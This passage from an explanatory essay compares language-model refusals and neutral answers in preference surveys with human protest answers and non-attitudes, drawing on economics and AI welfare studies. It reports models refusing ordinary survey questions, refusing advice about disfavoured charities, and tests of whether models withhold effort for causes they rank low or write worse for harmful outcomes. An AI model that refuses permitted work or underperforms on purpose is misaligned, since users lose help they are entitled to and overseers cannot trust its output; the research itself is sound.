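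The correlation between the two rankings depended heavily on which part allowed neutral answers. For Llama-3.1-405B, it was about 0.2 when both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers, and it also rose for many other models. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

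The rise supports taking neutral answers seriously. A model's forced answers seem to predict its choices elsewhere least well on the comparisons where it would answer neutrally if allowed, so forcing those answers adds noise to the ranking. But each correlation covers only 16 values, so it can change considerably if a few of them change places.

The fall could mean that the models have no stable ordering of these values once they are allowed to abstain, or there may be too little data to tell. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and linking all the values into one ranking takes at least 15 decisive comparisons. A model that is neutral on 90 percent of pairs leaves only 12. The researchers excluded models from the correlations only if more than 99 percent of their answers were neutral. The dilemmas provide many more questions than the abstract comparisons, but some models, including versions of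 Mistral-3-8B, gave neutral answers to nearly all of those as well.

An answer of "equal" ranks truthfulness and privacy at the same level, while "depends" leaves their relative order unspecified. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70 percent of cases, whereas Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends". Mahajan and colleagues discard both answers before ranking, arguing that keeping them would fill the ranking with ties. That is true of "equal" answers, but "depends" answers would leave gaps. The researchers recommend that future work represent neutral answers instead of dropping them.

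A "depends" answer to a dilemma is better evidence of incomparability than the same answer to an abstract question, because the dilemma supplies circumstances that the abstract question leaves out. Even so, the model may only be repeating a cautious phrase that its training encouraged. An "equal" answer isn't conclusive either, as Cettolin and Riedl's experiment with an indifference button showed. If a model calls two concrete outcomes equal, we can test that answer by slightly improving one of them and asking again. This is difficult with values like truthfulness, since it is unclear what a slightly better version of it would be.

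### Recognising that a ranking has a gap

All these methods assume that a model without a ranking can detect that it lacks one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested a related ability by giving four models someone else's preferences and asking questions that those preferences did not always answer.

Suppose a diner ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and tiramisu, and that swapping any dish in a meal for one she likes better improves the meal. She must then prefer a meal of pizza and burgers to one of sushi and tiramisu, because she likes pizza more than sushi and burgers more than tiramisu. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers pizza and tiramisu to sushi and burgers, because she likes pizza more than either dish in the other meal but tiramisu less than either.

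On open comparisons of this kind, where the correct answer is that one can't decide, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b gave that answer at most 20 percent of the time, and often never. They almost always picked the bundle that contained the single best item, even when the alternative was a much larger bundle, in some cases more than 20 items against one. They answered nearly all the questions with comparable bundles correctly, so the format wasn't too hard. They usually didn't mention that they were making an assumption. Even when the researchers gave credit for answers that stated the assumption, the best score was only 23 percent.

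Results were more mixed when the models received a list of pairwise preferences and had to work out whether one item ranked above another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised few or none of the cases where the list left the ranking undetermined. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of them, but apparently in part because it was too quick to answer that a ranking was undetermined. In the densest lists, when a chain of preferences did determine the ranking, GPT-5.2 found it only 17 percent of the time.

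Adding the option "not enough information to decide" raised all four models' accuracy on the open cases to 100 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose that option on questions that could be answered, and its accuracy on those fell from 100 to 33 percent.

Hosseini and colleagues tested how models reason about preferences written out in the prompt. A model asked about its own preferences has no such list to check, so it might do better or worse. The results are still relevant to self-reports. A model's failure to mention a gap in its preferences is weak evidence that there isn't one, because models can fill gaps with a rule they don't disclose. And if a model answers "depends" only when that option is offered, the answer may be a result of offering it.

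A survey can check for part of this with control questions, such as Nielsen and Rigotti's comparison of a gamble with itself. It could also include pairs where one outcome is plainly better, to catch models that abstain too readily. No such control exists for a real gap in a model's preferences, because nobody knows in advance which outcomes the model treats as incomparable. The model's choices after one outcome is slightly improved would be better evidence than its own report, since they can reveal a gap that the model fails to report.

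The difficulty also affects a proposal by Ruth Chang, the philosopher who defends parity. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), she argues that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human to decide. This works only if the machine recognises the choice as hard, and the models that ranked bundles by their best item without saying so would not have stopped.

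## Protest answers and refusals

A respondent who declines to choose may be giving a protest answer rather than finding the choice hard. Survey economists have argued for decades about how to treat protest answers, which usually look like genuine valuations of zero.

A zero answer can be a *true zero*, from someone who would give up nothing for the outcome, or a *protest zero*, from someone who values the outcome but objects to the survey's proposed way of providing, paying for or measuring it.

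### Telling a protest from a true zero

Protesters usually say that someone else should pay, that they don't trust the institution in charge, or that it is wrong to put a price on the good. Researchers look for these motives with a follow-up question. In a 1989 survey of New England households, Halstead, Luloff and Stevens, in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, asked whether people would give a stated sum each year to preserve wildlife such as the bald eagle. Anyone who said no chose one of five replies:

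- The sum was too high (with space to name a lower one).
- The money should come from taxes and licence fees.
- The eagle was worth nothing to them.
- The eagle was important, but they refused to put a dollar value on it.
- Some other reason, in their own words.

The researchers counted the tax reply and the refusal to name a value as protests. Of 305 respondents, 207 bid zero, and 98 of those were protesters by this rule. Only about a tenth of the zero bidders said the animals were worth nothing to them. Another 42 percent gave other reasons and were not counted as protesters, although some of them presumably objected to something too.

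Rankin and Robinson (2018) reviewed the literature in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies* and found that researchers have no agreed rule for separating protest answers from true zeros. Most studies treat "I can't afford it" as a true zero, but one called it a protest. One study counted people who doubted that a programme would work as true zeros, while another counted them as protesters. The results can be odd. For example, *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia* classifies people who wouldn't pay because they already supported bird conservation in other ways as having "true zero value" for threatened birds.

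The estimated share of protest answers depends on these rules. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, put it at about 20 percent across many studies. They cite a meta-analysis of 157 studies in which the share averaged 18 percent and was as high as 59 percent.

Most surveys ask only respondents who bid zero for their reasons. Frey and Pirscher asked all 1,335 respondents to a German survey on farm animal welfare, most of them recruited through a university mailing list. They classified 32 percent as protesters, but only 8 percent of the sample had both protested and bid zero. The other three quarters of the protesters named a price despite objecting, so a survey that looked for protests only among zero bids would have missed them.

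### What the treatment does to the average

Suppose 100 people answer a survey about the coral reef. Seventy would pay $30 on average, ten hold a true zero, and twenty protest.

| Treatment of the 20 protesters | Calculation | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | (70 × $30) / 100 | $21 |
| Drop them | (70 × $30) / 80 | $26.25 |
| Use their real value, if they would in fact pay $50 | (70 × $30 + 20 × $50) / 100 | $31 |

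Dropping the protesters gives the right answer only if they value the reef at $26.25 on average, as the other respondents do. If they would pay $50, perhaps because the people who care most about reefs also resent being charged for one, both standard treatments give too low a figure. If they would pay $10, the true mean is $23 and dropping them gives too high a figure. Researchers can't tell from the survey which of these is true, because the protesters didn't say what they would pay.

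In New England, dropping the protesters raised the average bid from $9.80 to $14.46. To estimate how much the protesters valued wildlife, Halstead and colleagues looked at what people had given to wildlife causes in the previous year. Among protesters, 24 percent had donated and the average gift was $11.61. Among the others, 38 percent had donated and the average gift was $34.00. So the protesters seem to have valued wildlife, but less than the others did, and neither $9.80 nor $14.46 is right.

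The researchers recommend reporting a range. The low end counts protests as zeros, and the high end assigns protesters the mean of the other respondents. For the reef, the range would be $21 to $26.25. The high end is an upper bound only if protesters value the good no more than others do, so if protesters would pay $50, the true mean would be above the range.

Dropping protesters can lower an estimate. When Halstead and colleagues fitted a curve to yes and no answers at different prices, dropping the protests raised the median from $7 to $9 but cut the mean from $20.43 to $15.77. A likely reason is that protesters say no even at very low prices, which flattens the fitted curve and so implies that more people would pay very large sums.

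### Modelling the missing values

Researchers can also try to estimate what the protesters would have paid. The best-known method is the Heckman selection model, which has one equation for whether a person answers the valuation question in earnest and another for how much she would pay. If unmeasured traits affect both, the people who answer are not typical. Their average then differs from the average for everyone by

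ρσ × φ(z) / Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the share of people who don't protest, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. σ measures how widely the amounts vary, and ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on answering and on the amount. In the reef survey, Φ(z) is 0.8, so the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.35. If ρσ were −$13.57, the people who answered would average $4.75 less than the whole group, and the corrected mean would be $31. If ρ were zero, dropping the protesters would not bias the mean.

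Estimating ρ is difficult because protesters give no amounts. The estimate must rely on the assumed bell curves, or on some trait that affects whether people protest but not how much they value the good. Halstead and colleagues tried to predict protests from 17 characteristics, including age, income, education and hunting. Their model explained less than 10 percent of the variation and correctly identified only 28 percent of the protesters.

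Weak predictors also limit *imputation*, which gives each protester a value based on similar people who did answer. If the available traits only weakly predict who protests or what they would pay, the imputed values will be close to the sample mean, and the result will be nearly the same as dropping the protesters. Rankin and Robinson still prefer statistical corrections to deletion, because protesters are unlikely to be representative of the population. They report that the NOAA panel similarly worried that deleting answers could leave a sample of "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts".

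### Arguing people out of a protest

In *'When to take "no" for an answer'?*, Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012) tried to change protesters' minds with *entreaties*, half-page texts that invited people to set aside their objections and think about the outcome.

The first survey asked Londoners about paying more income tax to expand protected areas in developing countries. Some questionnaires included a text about corruption and weak institutions. Protest answers were about a third less common with the text. But the text may also have slightly reduced true zeros, which suggests that it made people more willing to pay whether or not they had an objection.

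In the second survey, interviewers asked households in and around London and Oxford about paying higher water bills to make shortages less likely. They read the entreaty only to the 187 people who had protested, and 56 of them then agreed to pay something. These 56 offered an estimated average of £25.60 a year, compared with £30.17 among people who had agreed when first asked. A model based on the characteristics of the 56 predicted that they would offer £33.77.

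Atkinson and colleagues give two explanations for the low offers. The converts may have valued the scheme less because they still had reservations about it. Or they may have taken the entreaty as a hint that their first answer was wrong and named a small sum to satisfy the interviewer, in which case the entreaty itself produced the offers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. However, 131 of the 187 protesters kept to their answer under some pressure, which makes mere carelessness an unlikely reason for their protests.

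### Noise, or a preference about the decision

Researchers who drop protest answers regard them as noise. Rankin and Robinson quote the economist A. M. Freeman, who argued that if someone bids zero because he already has a right to the good, the bid "is not an indicator of his true valuation".

Other economists think a protest can be a valid answer. Halstead and colleagues cite the argument that respondents are valuing a whole policy, including who runs it and who pays. A customer who thinks her water company should fund a reservoir from its profits opposes the proposed scheme, however much she values a reliable supply. Frey and Pirscher add that many protesters have moral reasons, so deleting their answers removes some of the attitudes that a survey about animal welfare should capture.

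Much of this dispute depends on how the stated value will be used. An objection to higher bills is relevant when a regulator is deciding whether to approve a reservoir paid for through water bills, but not when a court is working out how much harm an oil spill did. A respondent who writes zero because the oil company should pay has said nothing about the size of the loss, and the court may be about to make the company pay. Atkinson and colleagues accept that people may have preferences about how a good is provided, but they wanted to value the outcome alone, so they treated those objections as something to remove.

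Protesters who refuse to name a price are a harder case. Someone who thinks taxes should pay for eagles may well have a figure in mind, and a survey with a different payment method might elicit it. But 37 percent of the 98 protesters in New England said the eagle was important and wouldn't put a dollar value on it. Someone who gives this answer may have no figure, because she finds eagles and dollars incomparable. If so, the last row of the reef table has no correct entry for her. Researchers who drop her, impute a value or argue with her are all assuming that she has a figure and is withholding it.

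### Refusals by language models

The most detailed counts of refusals by language models come from Hung, an independent author who did the study during a research sprint, so they need replication. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4 percent of the scored questions and gave malformed replies to another 14.7 percent. Only 63.3 percent of its replies were usable.

Refusals also depended on the format. The eight models together refused 8.6 percent of the questions that asked directly for an exchange rate between outcomes, the highest rate for any format. Of the answers to these questions, 71.9 percent were usable, compared with 92.3 percent for a format that described intensities in words. Hung's percentages imply that Claude refused more than half of its 300 exchange-rate questions, because the other models refused too rarely to account for the total.

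Every scorable exchange rate Claude gave was exactly zero. A survey economist would ask why, but each of Hung's prompts was a single turn. The zeros could mean that Claude would give up nothing for any of the outcomes, or that it objects to trading them. The question format may also make a zero more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused none of the study's questions, yet 96 percent of its exchange rates were also zero.

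Missing scores were concentrated in three models. Hermes lost 30.4 percent of its scores, mainly because its replies ran past the length limit. Claude lost 10.4 percent, and Llama lost a handful. Hung's main analysis requires a complete set of scores, so it leaves out all three models. This resembles dropping protesters, except that it removes every answer a model gave. The remaining five models almost never refused, so conclusions about them may not apply to a model that refuses.

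Other researchers have in effect treated refusals as values. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between sure payments and gambles. Their introduction describes Claude Opus 5.5 as showing "more extreme risk aversion" because it refused very often. But a model that refuses to choose has not chosen the sure payment, just as a protester who writes zero hasn't said that the reef is worthless.

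Counting a refusal as a low score can be reasonable in a different kind of test. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which grades replies to questions about mental health, scores refusals like any other reply, usually near or below zero, and a user who asked for help and got none has received a poor reply. Claude Opus 5 refused in only 10 of the 610 conversations, so excluding them barely changed its result. The choice would matter much more at a refusal rate of 18 percent.

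### What a refusal could mean

When a person gives a protest answer, economists usually assume that she has a reason and that she values the good in question. Either assumption may be wrong for a language model. The model may refuse because it was trained to do so when certain topics or phrases appear, regardless of the outcomes being compared. It may object to the question, for example because it rejects trading one welfare outcome against another. Or it may have no preference, and refuse where a person would say they had none.

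Follow-up questions could help to separate these, because they predict different changes in behaviour:

| Follow-up | Trained policy | Objection to the question | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same outcomes in different words, or swap their order | refusals may stop | refusals continue | refusals continue |
| Ask for a choice instead of an exchange rate | refusals continue if the topic sets them off | refusals stop if pricing was the problem | refusals continue |
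| Offer a pair in which one outcome is plainly better | refusals continue | refusals continue if the objection still applies | refusals stop |
| Add "I have no preference" as an answer | refusals continue | refusals continue | model picks the new answer |

In Hung's counts, which supply part of the second row, Claude refused to give exchange rates much more often than it refused the other formats, although the outcomes were the same. This fits an objection to pricing, but a policy learned in training against trading off serious outcomes would produce the same pattern. So would incomparability, because a model that finds two outcomes incomparable can't honestly state an exchange rate between them but can still pick one when forced to.

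A policy and an objection can also have the same origin. If training gave a model a general reluctance to price lives, and that reluctance depends on whether a question really involves pricing lives, it can reasonably be called an objection. If the model refuses because the word "shutdown" appears, even in a question about a factory, it is only reacting to the word. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by removing the supposed reason from the question and checking whether the model still refuses.

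Asking again with an entreaty is less useful. A researcher could tell the model that the scenario is hypothetical and that any answer is acceptable. But developers train these models to follow instructions, so the model may answer only because the second request was more insistent. Such answers would be like the small sums that Atkinson's converts offered, and researchers should at least report them separately.

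Examining a model's internals does not yet show whether a model that refuses to state a preference has none or is declining to report one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studies a rough parallel, comparing refusals where a model lacks the knowledge to answer with refusals where the request is unsafe. In the open-weight models it examines, both kinds share a dominant internal signal, and each also has more specific signals. The experiments did not involve preferences, but they suggest that detecting a general refusal signal wouldn't tell researchers which kind of refusal they had.

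### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Researchers can follow up by asking the model why it refused, as they do with people. People's explanations are imperfect, and models' explanations have further problems. Halstead and colleagues warn that, when given a list of reasons, some human respondents may pick whichever sounds most palatable.

A model's explanation for a refusal may not give the actual cause, partly because of when the explanation is written. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model that doesn't reason before it answers must settle whether to refuse before it produces the first token of its reply. Any explanation comes afterwards, and may describe a likely reason instead of the real one. In the four open-source reasoning models they studied, the written reasoning did influence whether the model refused,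 so it is better evidence than an explanation given later. But in models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused, regardless of the argument that followed.

A model's explanation for refusing may be something it learned to write in training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the example refusals used in safety training into a statement of refusal and a rationale, and trains models on the rationale alone or on both. A model trained on such examples could give a standard rationale even if something else caused the refusal. Models may also refuse without an explanation, as GPT-4o did in 92 percent of its refusals to harmful requests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026).

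Models can predict some of their own refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested this by asking a model whether it would refuse a request, then making the same request in a fresh conversation. High-confidence predictions from well-calibrated models were nearly always right. But a model could predict a refusal without being able to identify its cause, just as someone can know she always says no to door-to-door salesmen without being sure why.

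An explanation is still worth collecting, because researchers can test it. If Claude says it won't put a price on memory loss, they can remove the price from the question and see whether it answers. They should also ask for reasons when the model does answer, because most of the protesters in Frey and Pirscher's survey named a sum, and a model told to reply with one letter has no way to object.

### Opt-outs in welfare assessments

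Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by making refusal one of the options. Anthropic did so in the welfare assessment it published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a LessWrong post that copies the method, Anthropic turned choices between tasks into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and set the opt-out's rating to zero. Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so setting one rating to zero doesn't change them. A negative rating then means that the model would usually rather opt out than do the task. For a task rated −100, the Elo formula predicts that the model would choose the task over opting out 36 percent of the time.

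Treating opting out as one more item in a complete ranking is better than dropping refusals, since it keeps the information that the model would rather not do something. But opting out then gets a single score, which can't show whether the model dislikes a task, follows a rule against it, or rejects the comparison.

The same assessment also tested behaviour. Anthropic created 850 simulated users, had an auditing model play them in conversation with Claude, and let Claude end the conversation at any time. For each of 18 categories, it measured the share of conversations that Claude ended before the seventh turn. The share was highest for requests for things like extremist material or non-consensual sexual content and lowest for ordinary work such as coding and explaining concepts, so whether Claude left depended on the type of request.

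Anthropic took the pattern as further evidence that Claude may have genuine preferences, but urged extreme caution about all its welfare findings. The conversations Claude ended most were largely the kind that safety training teaches it to refuse, so a trained refusal policy would produce the same pattern. Task ratings have the same weakness. The summary *Task Preferences* reports that in the later assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs, how harmless a task seemed was one of the strongest predictors of whether models preferred it. Conversations in which a user is abusive but asks for nothing harmful would be more informative, because a rule against harmful content would not explain why Claude left them.

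Anthropic has since allowed some Claude models to end such conversations with real users, as a precaution in case the models have welfare. The precaution has little downside, so Anthropic can offer it without knowing whether a model leaves because it wants to or only because it is following a trained rule. But a ranking of the model's preferences would be wrong if it recorded that rule as a preference.

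## Answers given where there is no preference

Unlike protesters, who have a view but won't state it in the form the survey requires, some respondents have no view and answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers, now called *non-attitudes*, in 1964. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who apply this research to AI training in *Position*, call the repeated answers essentially random.

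Converse doubted that people's answers changed because they had changed their minds, since answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. Suppose that answers split evenly between yes and no and correlate at 0.3 over two years. If everyone's opinion drifts steadily, the correlation over four years should be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If 30 percent of people hold a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin each time, the correlation stays at 0.3 however long the gap. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern, because people with steady opinions may answer them erratically. A retest therefore shows that answers are unstable, but not whether the respondent or the question is the cause.

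### Preferences built while answering

Many answers fall between a settled opinion and a random choice. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking and instead construct a preference from whatever considerations come to mind when someone asks. A woman who has just read about fishing jobs may judge the coral reef by its effect on employment, but she may judge it by its fish after watching a film about diving. Wording can also affect preferences. People react differently to a treatment described as having a "90% survival rate" than to the same treatment described as having a "10% mortality rate".

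Researchers can still learn something from a constructed preference, since the woman does care about both jobs and fish. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks one option in 75 percent of contexts, we can reasonably call that a weak preference. They object that a random utility model would fit the same scores even if the 75 percent came from the wording of the question.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

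Constructed answers can be very orderly. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that a random device might make the purchase real.

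The digits carried no information about the products, but they strongly affected how much students would pay. For the keyboard, students with digits in the top fifth would pay $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth $16. Across the six products, students with above-median digits offered between 57 and 107 percent more than the others. Yet over 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the better of two wines above the other. Ariely and colleagues called this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent rankings *coherent arbitrariness*.

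Suppose two people are asked what they would pay to save a tenth of a reef, half of it and all of it. One sees a low number first and answers $5, $15 and $25, while the other sees a high number first and answers $20, $60 and $100. Both would pay more to save more of the reef, and both value the whole reef at five times as much as a tenth of it, so both would pass any test of order or proportion. Yet the second person's prices are four times as high only because of the number she saw first. Her coherent answers therefore don't prove that she had a price in mind before she was asked.

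The students presumably preferred the better wine before anyone asked. They seem not to have known how much money wine was worth to them, so the experiment casts more doubt on valuations than on rankings. But a 2006 sequel found that even the direction of a preference could be arbitrary. Students offered money to hear Ariely read poetry if they were first asked whether they would pay, and demanded money if they were first asked whether they would accept payment. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings. The usual size of such effects is in dispute, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker ones in similar experiments in 2012.

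A language model queried without memory can't carry a number from one answer into the next. If its answers still fit one ranking, the cause must be wording that the prompts share or a disposition left by training. Researchers can test for the effect of shared wording by changing it. A disposition left by training is harder to test for, and an accident of the training text could have set the model's starting point, much as arbitrary digits set the starting point for students' answers in anchoring experiments.

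### How surveys look for missing preferences

Surveys can offer "don't know" as an answer. They can also begin with a *filter question*, which asks whether the respondent has an opinion, and put the main question only to those who do. The equivalent in a referendum question is a *no-vote option*, which the NOAA panel recommended adding to the usual choice between voting for and against.

Survey researchers disagree about whether offering an explicit "don't know" option helps. Carson and Hanemann note that some people choose it because they have no opinion, and others because they want to finish quickly. They cite a review of nine experiments by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, which found that leaving the option out didn't lower the quality of the answers. When researchers included it, they often lost a substantial amount of useful information.

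*Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1998; results listed in the working-paper version by Kopp, Smith and colleagues, 1995) tested the panel's recommendation to offer a "would not vote" option. The test used face-to-face interviews and the questionnaire from Alaska's study of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. When the researchers counted "would not vote" as a vote against, offering the option changed neither the split between for and against nor the estimated willingness to pay. It also didn't change the answers' *construct validity*, which is usually judged by whether answers vary with people's incomes and attitudes as theory predicts.

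Suppose 35 people in 100 vote for a programme and 65 vote against it. If they can also say they wouldn't vote, 35 vote for it, 50 vote against it, and 15 choose the new option. All 15 came from the "no" side, so people without a view were not inflating the estimate of support. Excluding those 15 would raise the share in favour to 41 percent.

A "no" leaves things as they are, which makes it a natural answer for someone with no opinion. The result therefore doesn't show that the 15 opposed the programme. A forced choice between two outcomes has no such default, so when a language model habitually picks one letter, researchers can't count that as opposition to either outcome.

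Some valuation surveys also ask people to rate how certain they are of their answers. Carson and Hanemann warn that one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 5, and that some people take the question as a challenge to their answer. People whose true value is close to the price will also be unsure, even if they have a definite preference.

A simple retest is less informative for a language model than for a person. A model's weights don't change between tests, so the same prompt gives practically the same probabilities a month later. To test whether a model's answers are stable, researchers have to change something that shouldn't affect them.

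In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave models a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, with each item in a separate query. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. Claude Opus 4 averaged 178 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation below 5. When it was also told to reply in a code block, its average rose to 204 and varied just as little. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge whether a short fictional dialogue was fit for a newspaper.

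Someone who only repeated the original prompt would have concluded that each model had a stable view of its own wellbeing. The answers also passed a check for contradictions within each version, much as the students' prices were consistent with one another even though their overall level was arbitrary. But a model can pass that check perfectly by answering "neither agree nor disagree" to every item. This gives a total of 168, close to the original scores of Opus 4 (178), Claude Sonnet 4 (170) and Hermes 3.1 (161). These models may have been giving mostly neutral answers until the extra task disrupted this pattern.

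### What a missing preference would be in a language model

A person lacks a preference between two outcomes if nothing about her determines her choice before she is asked. In a language model, the weights and the prompt always fix the probability of each answer, so lacking a preference has to mean something else. It could mean that the answer depends on the letter labeling each option or on the wording of the question, and not on the outcomes. On a stricter standard, a model has a preference only if the outcomes also affect something it does besides giving these answers.

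By the first standard, the models that Mazeika and colleagues studied had preferences over many pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also treat the fitted utilities as values, which may come to guide what a model does as it gains independence. Zhou and Ackerman are more sceptical. They hold that coherent choices are not evidence of anything that motivates the model, and that the utilities describe how it answers one kind of question.

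A third position is that the ranking belongs to a character the model plays. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In their example, a model playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final answer, the model may name a different object each time, always one that fits its earlier replies. It never chose an object, but answered as if it had. Similarly, a model that states a preference may be saying what the helpful assistant that developers trained it to play would say. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model simulate a politician, its ranking changed with the role.

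On the persona view, the ranking still matters because the model usually plays the same assistant, whose preferences may guide what it does. But the view changes which behavior we should expect the ranking to predict. An assistant that cares more about one charity than another might recommend it to a user, yet still do its best work whichever charity benefits. We would expect the utilities to affect both the recommendation and the work if they were the model's own goals, and to have little effect on either if they only described answers to survey questions.

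### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. They then measured behaviour in separate queries, without telling the models to act on their preferences.

The models' advice closely followed their preferences. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to, the ranking implied by the advice correlated with the preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. But the models may treat "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" as almost the same question, and answer both by judging which cause is worthier. The researchers also acknowledged to the models that the decision was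 subjective, which may have invited the models to use their own preferences.

All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 to 0.83. The preferences could have caused the refusals, or the models could have learned both to avoid controversial organisations and to rank them low. Slama and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

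In the test of task performance, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after being told that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In the clearest case, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the model's least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its most preferred.

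The researchers also tried longer tasks that required web searches, programming or hacking, and found no significant differences between each model's five favourite recipients and its five least favourite. The web-search benchmark had 53 tasks, which each model attempted five times for each recipient, making 1,325 attempts per group. A gap of two percentage points between groups of that size could easily be chance, so the experiment would have missed an effect as small as the one on yes-or-no questions. But the results do suggest that the models weren't withholding much effort from causes they ranked low.

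### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the quality of a model's writing varied with the outcome promised for winning. They fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The entries were paired, with one written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models compared the entries in each pair without seeing the promised outcomes.

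Across 8,400 pairs of entries, the one written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

A result like this could mean that the judges couldn't detect better writing, or that the models were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both by changing other parts of the prompt:

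| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Promise a highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Urge the model to make its best effort | 76.8% |
| Call the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promise a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could write better, and the judges noticed when they did. The writing also got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, which shows that a promise can affect it. But Zhou and Ackerman picked the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the drop in quality may reflect that training rather than a ranking of outcomes. In three of the four lists, even the low-ranked outcomes were lives saved, so the main test mostly compared good outcomes with better ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since the prospect of saving 1,000 people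 produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

### Choosing what to read

Tagliabue and Dung found more agreement between models' stated preferences and their behavior. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times in each of three wordings. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often named consciousness. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of 20 letters. One room held letters on the topics the model had named, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The model toured the rooms first to see what each contained.

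The researchers ran ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, the model could explore freely. In the second, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and the room of criticism cost two. In the third, the model earned two coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for the room of criticism. The table gives the favourite room's share of the letters read. A model that chose letters at random would average 25 percent.

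| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named. Because these choices weren't answers to a question about preferences, they count against the view that stated preferences describe only survey answers. Sonnet 3.7 showed no such tendency.

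The results with coins are harder to interpret because nobody told the models what the coins were for. Tagliabue and Dung argue that 25 percent still indicates a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as another, which would follow if the models valued coins. The coins also depended on entering a room, not on reading there, so in some sessions models went in and out of the room of criticism to collect payment without opening a letter. Opus 4 once stopped visiting rooms altogether and wrote that it had to "resist the temptation" to accumulate coins.

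Tagliabue and Dung count a correlation between a model's stated interests and its choices as a preference. They don't claim to have shown that the models have preferences in a more demanding sense, which might require consciousness or a particular internal structure. They also acknowledge that views of language models as role-players or pattern-completers are flexible enough to fit their results. A model playing a philosophical assistant would say that it likes discussing consciousness and would also go to the room where it can.

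### Whether the failed tests count against the rankings

The rankings seem to predict a model's later choices among similar options, whether charities or topics, but hardly at all how well it does a task. Someone who thinks the rankings reflect real preferences can reply that a preference need not raise effort. A conscientious translator, for example, takes the same care whichever charity will receive her fee. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences. If so, the preferences could still matter where that training is weaker or the task is ambiguous. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of a model that received different amounts of helpfulness training.

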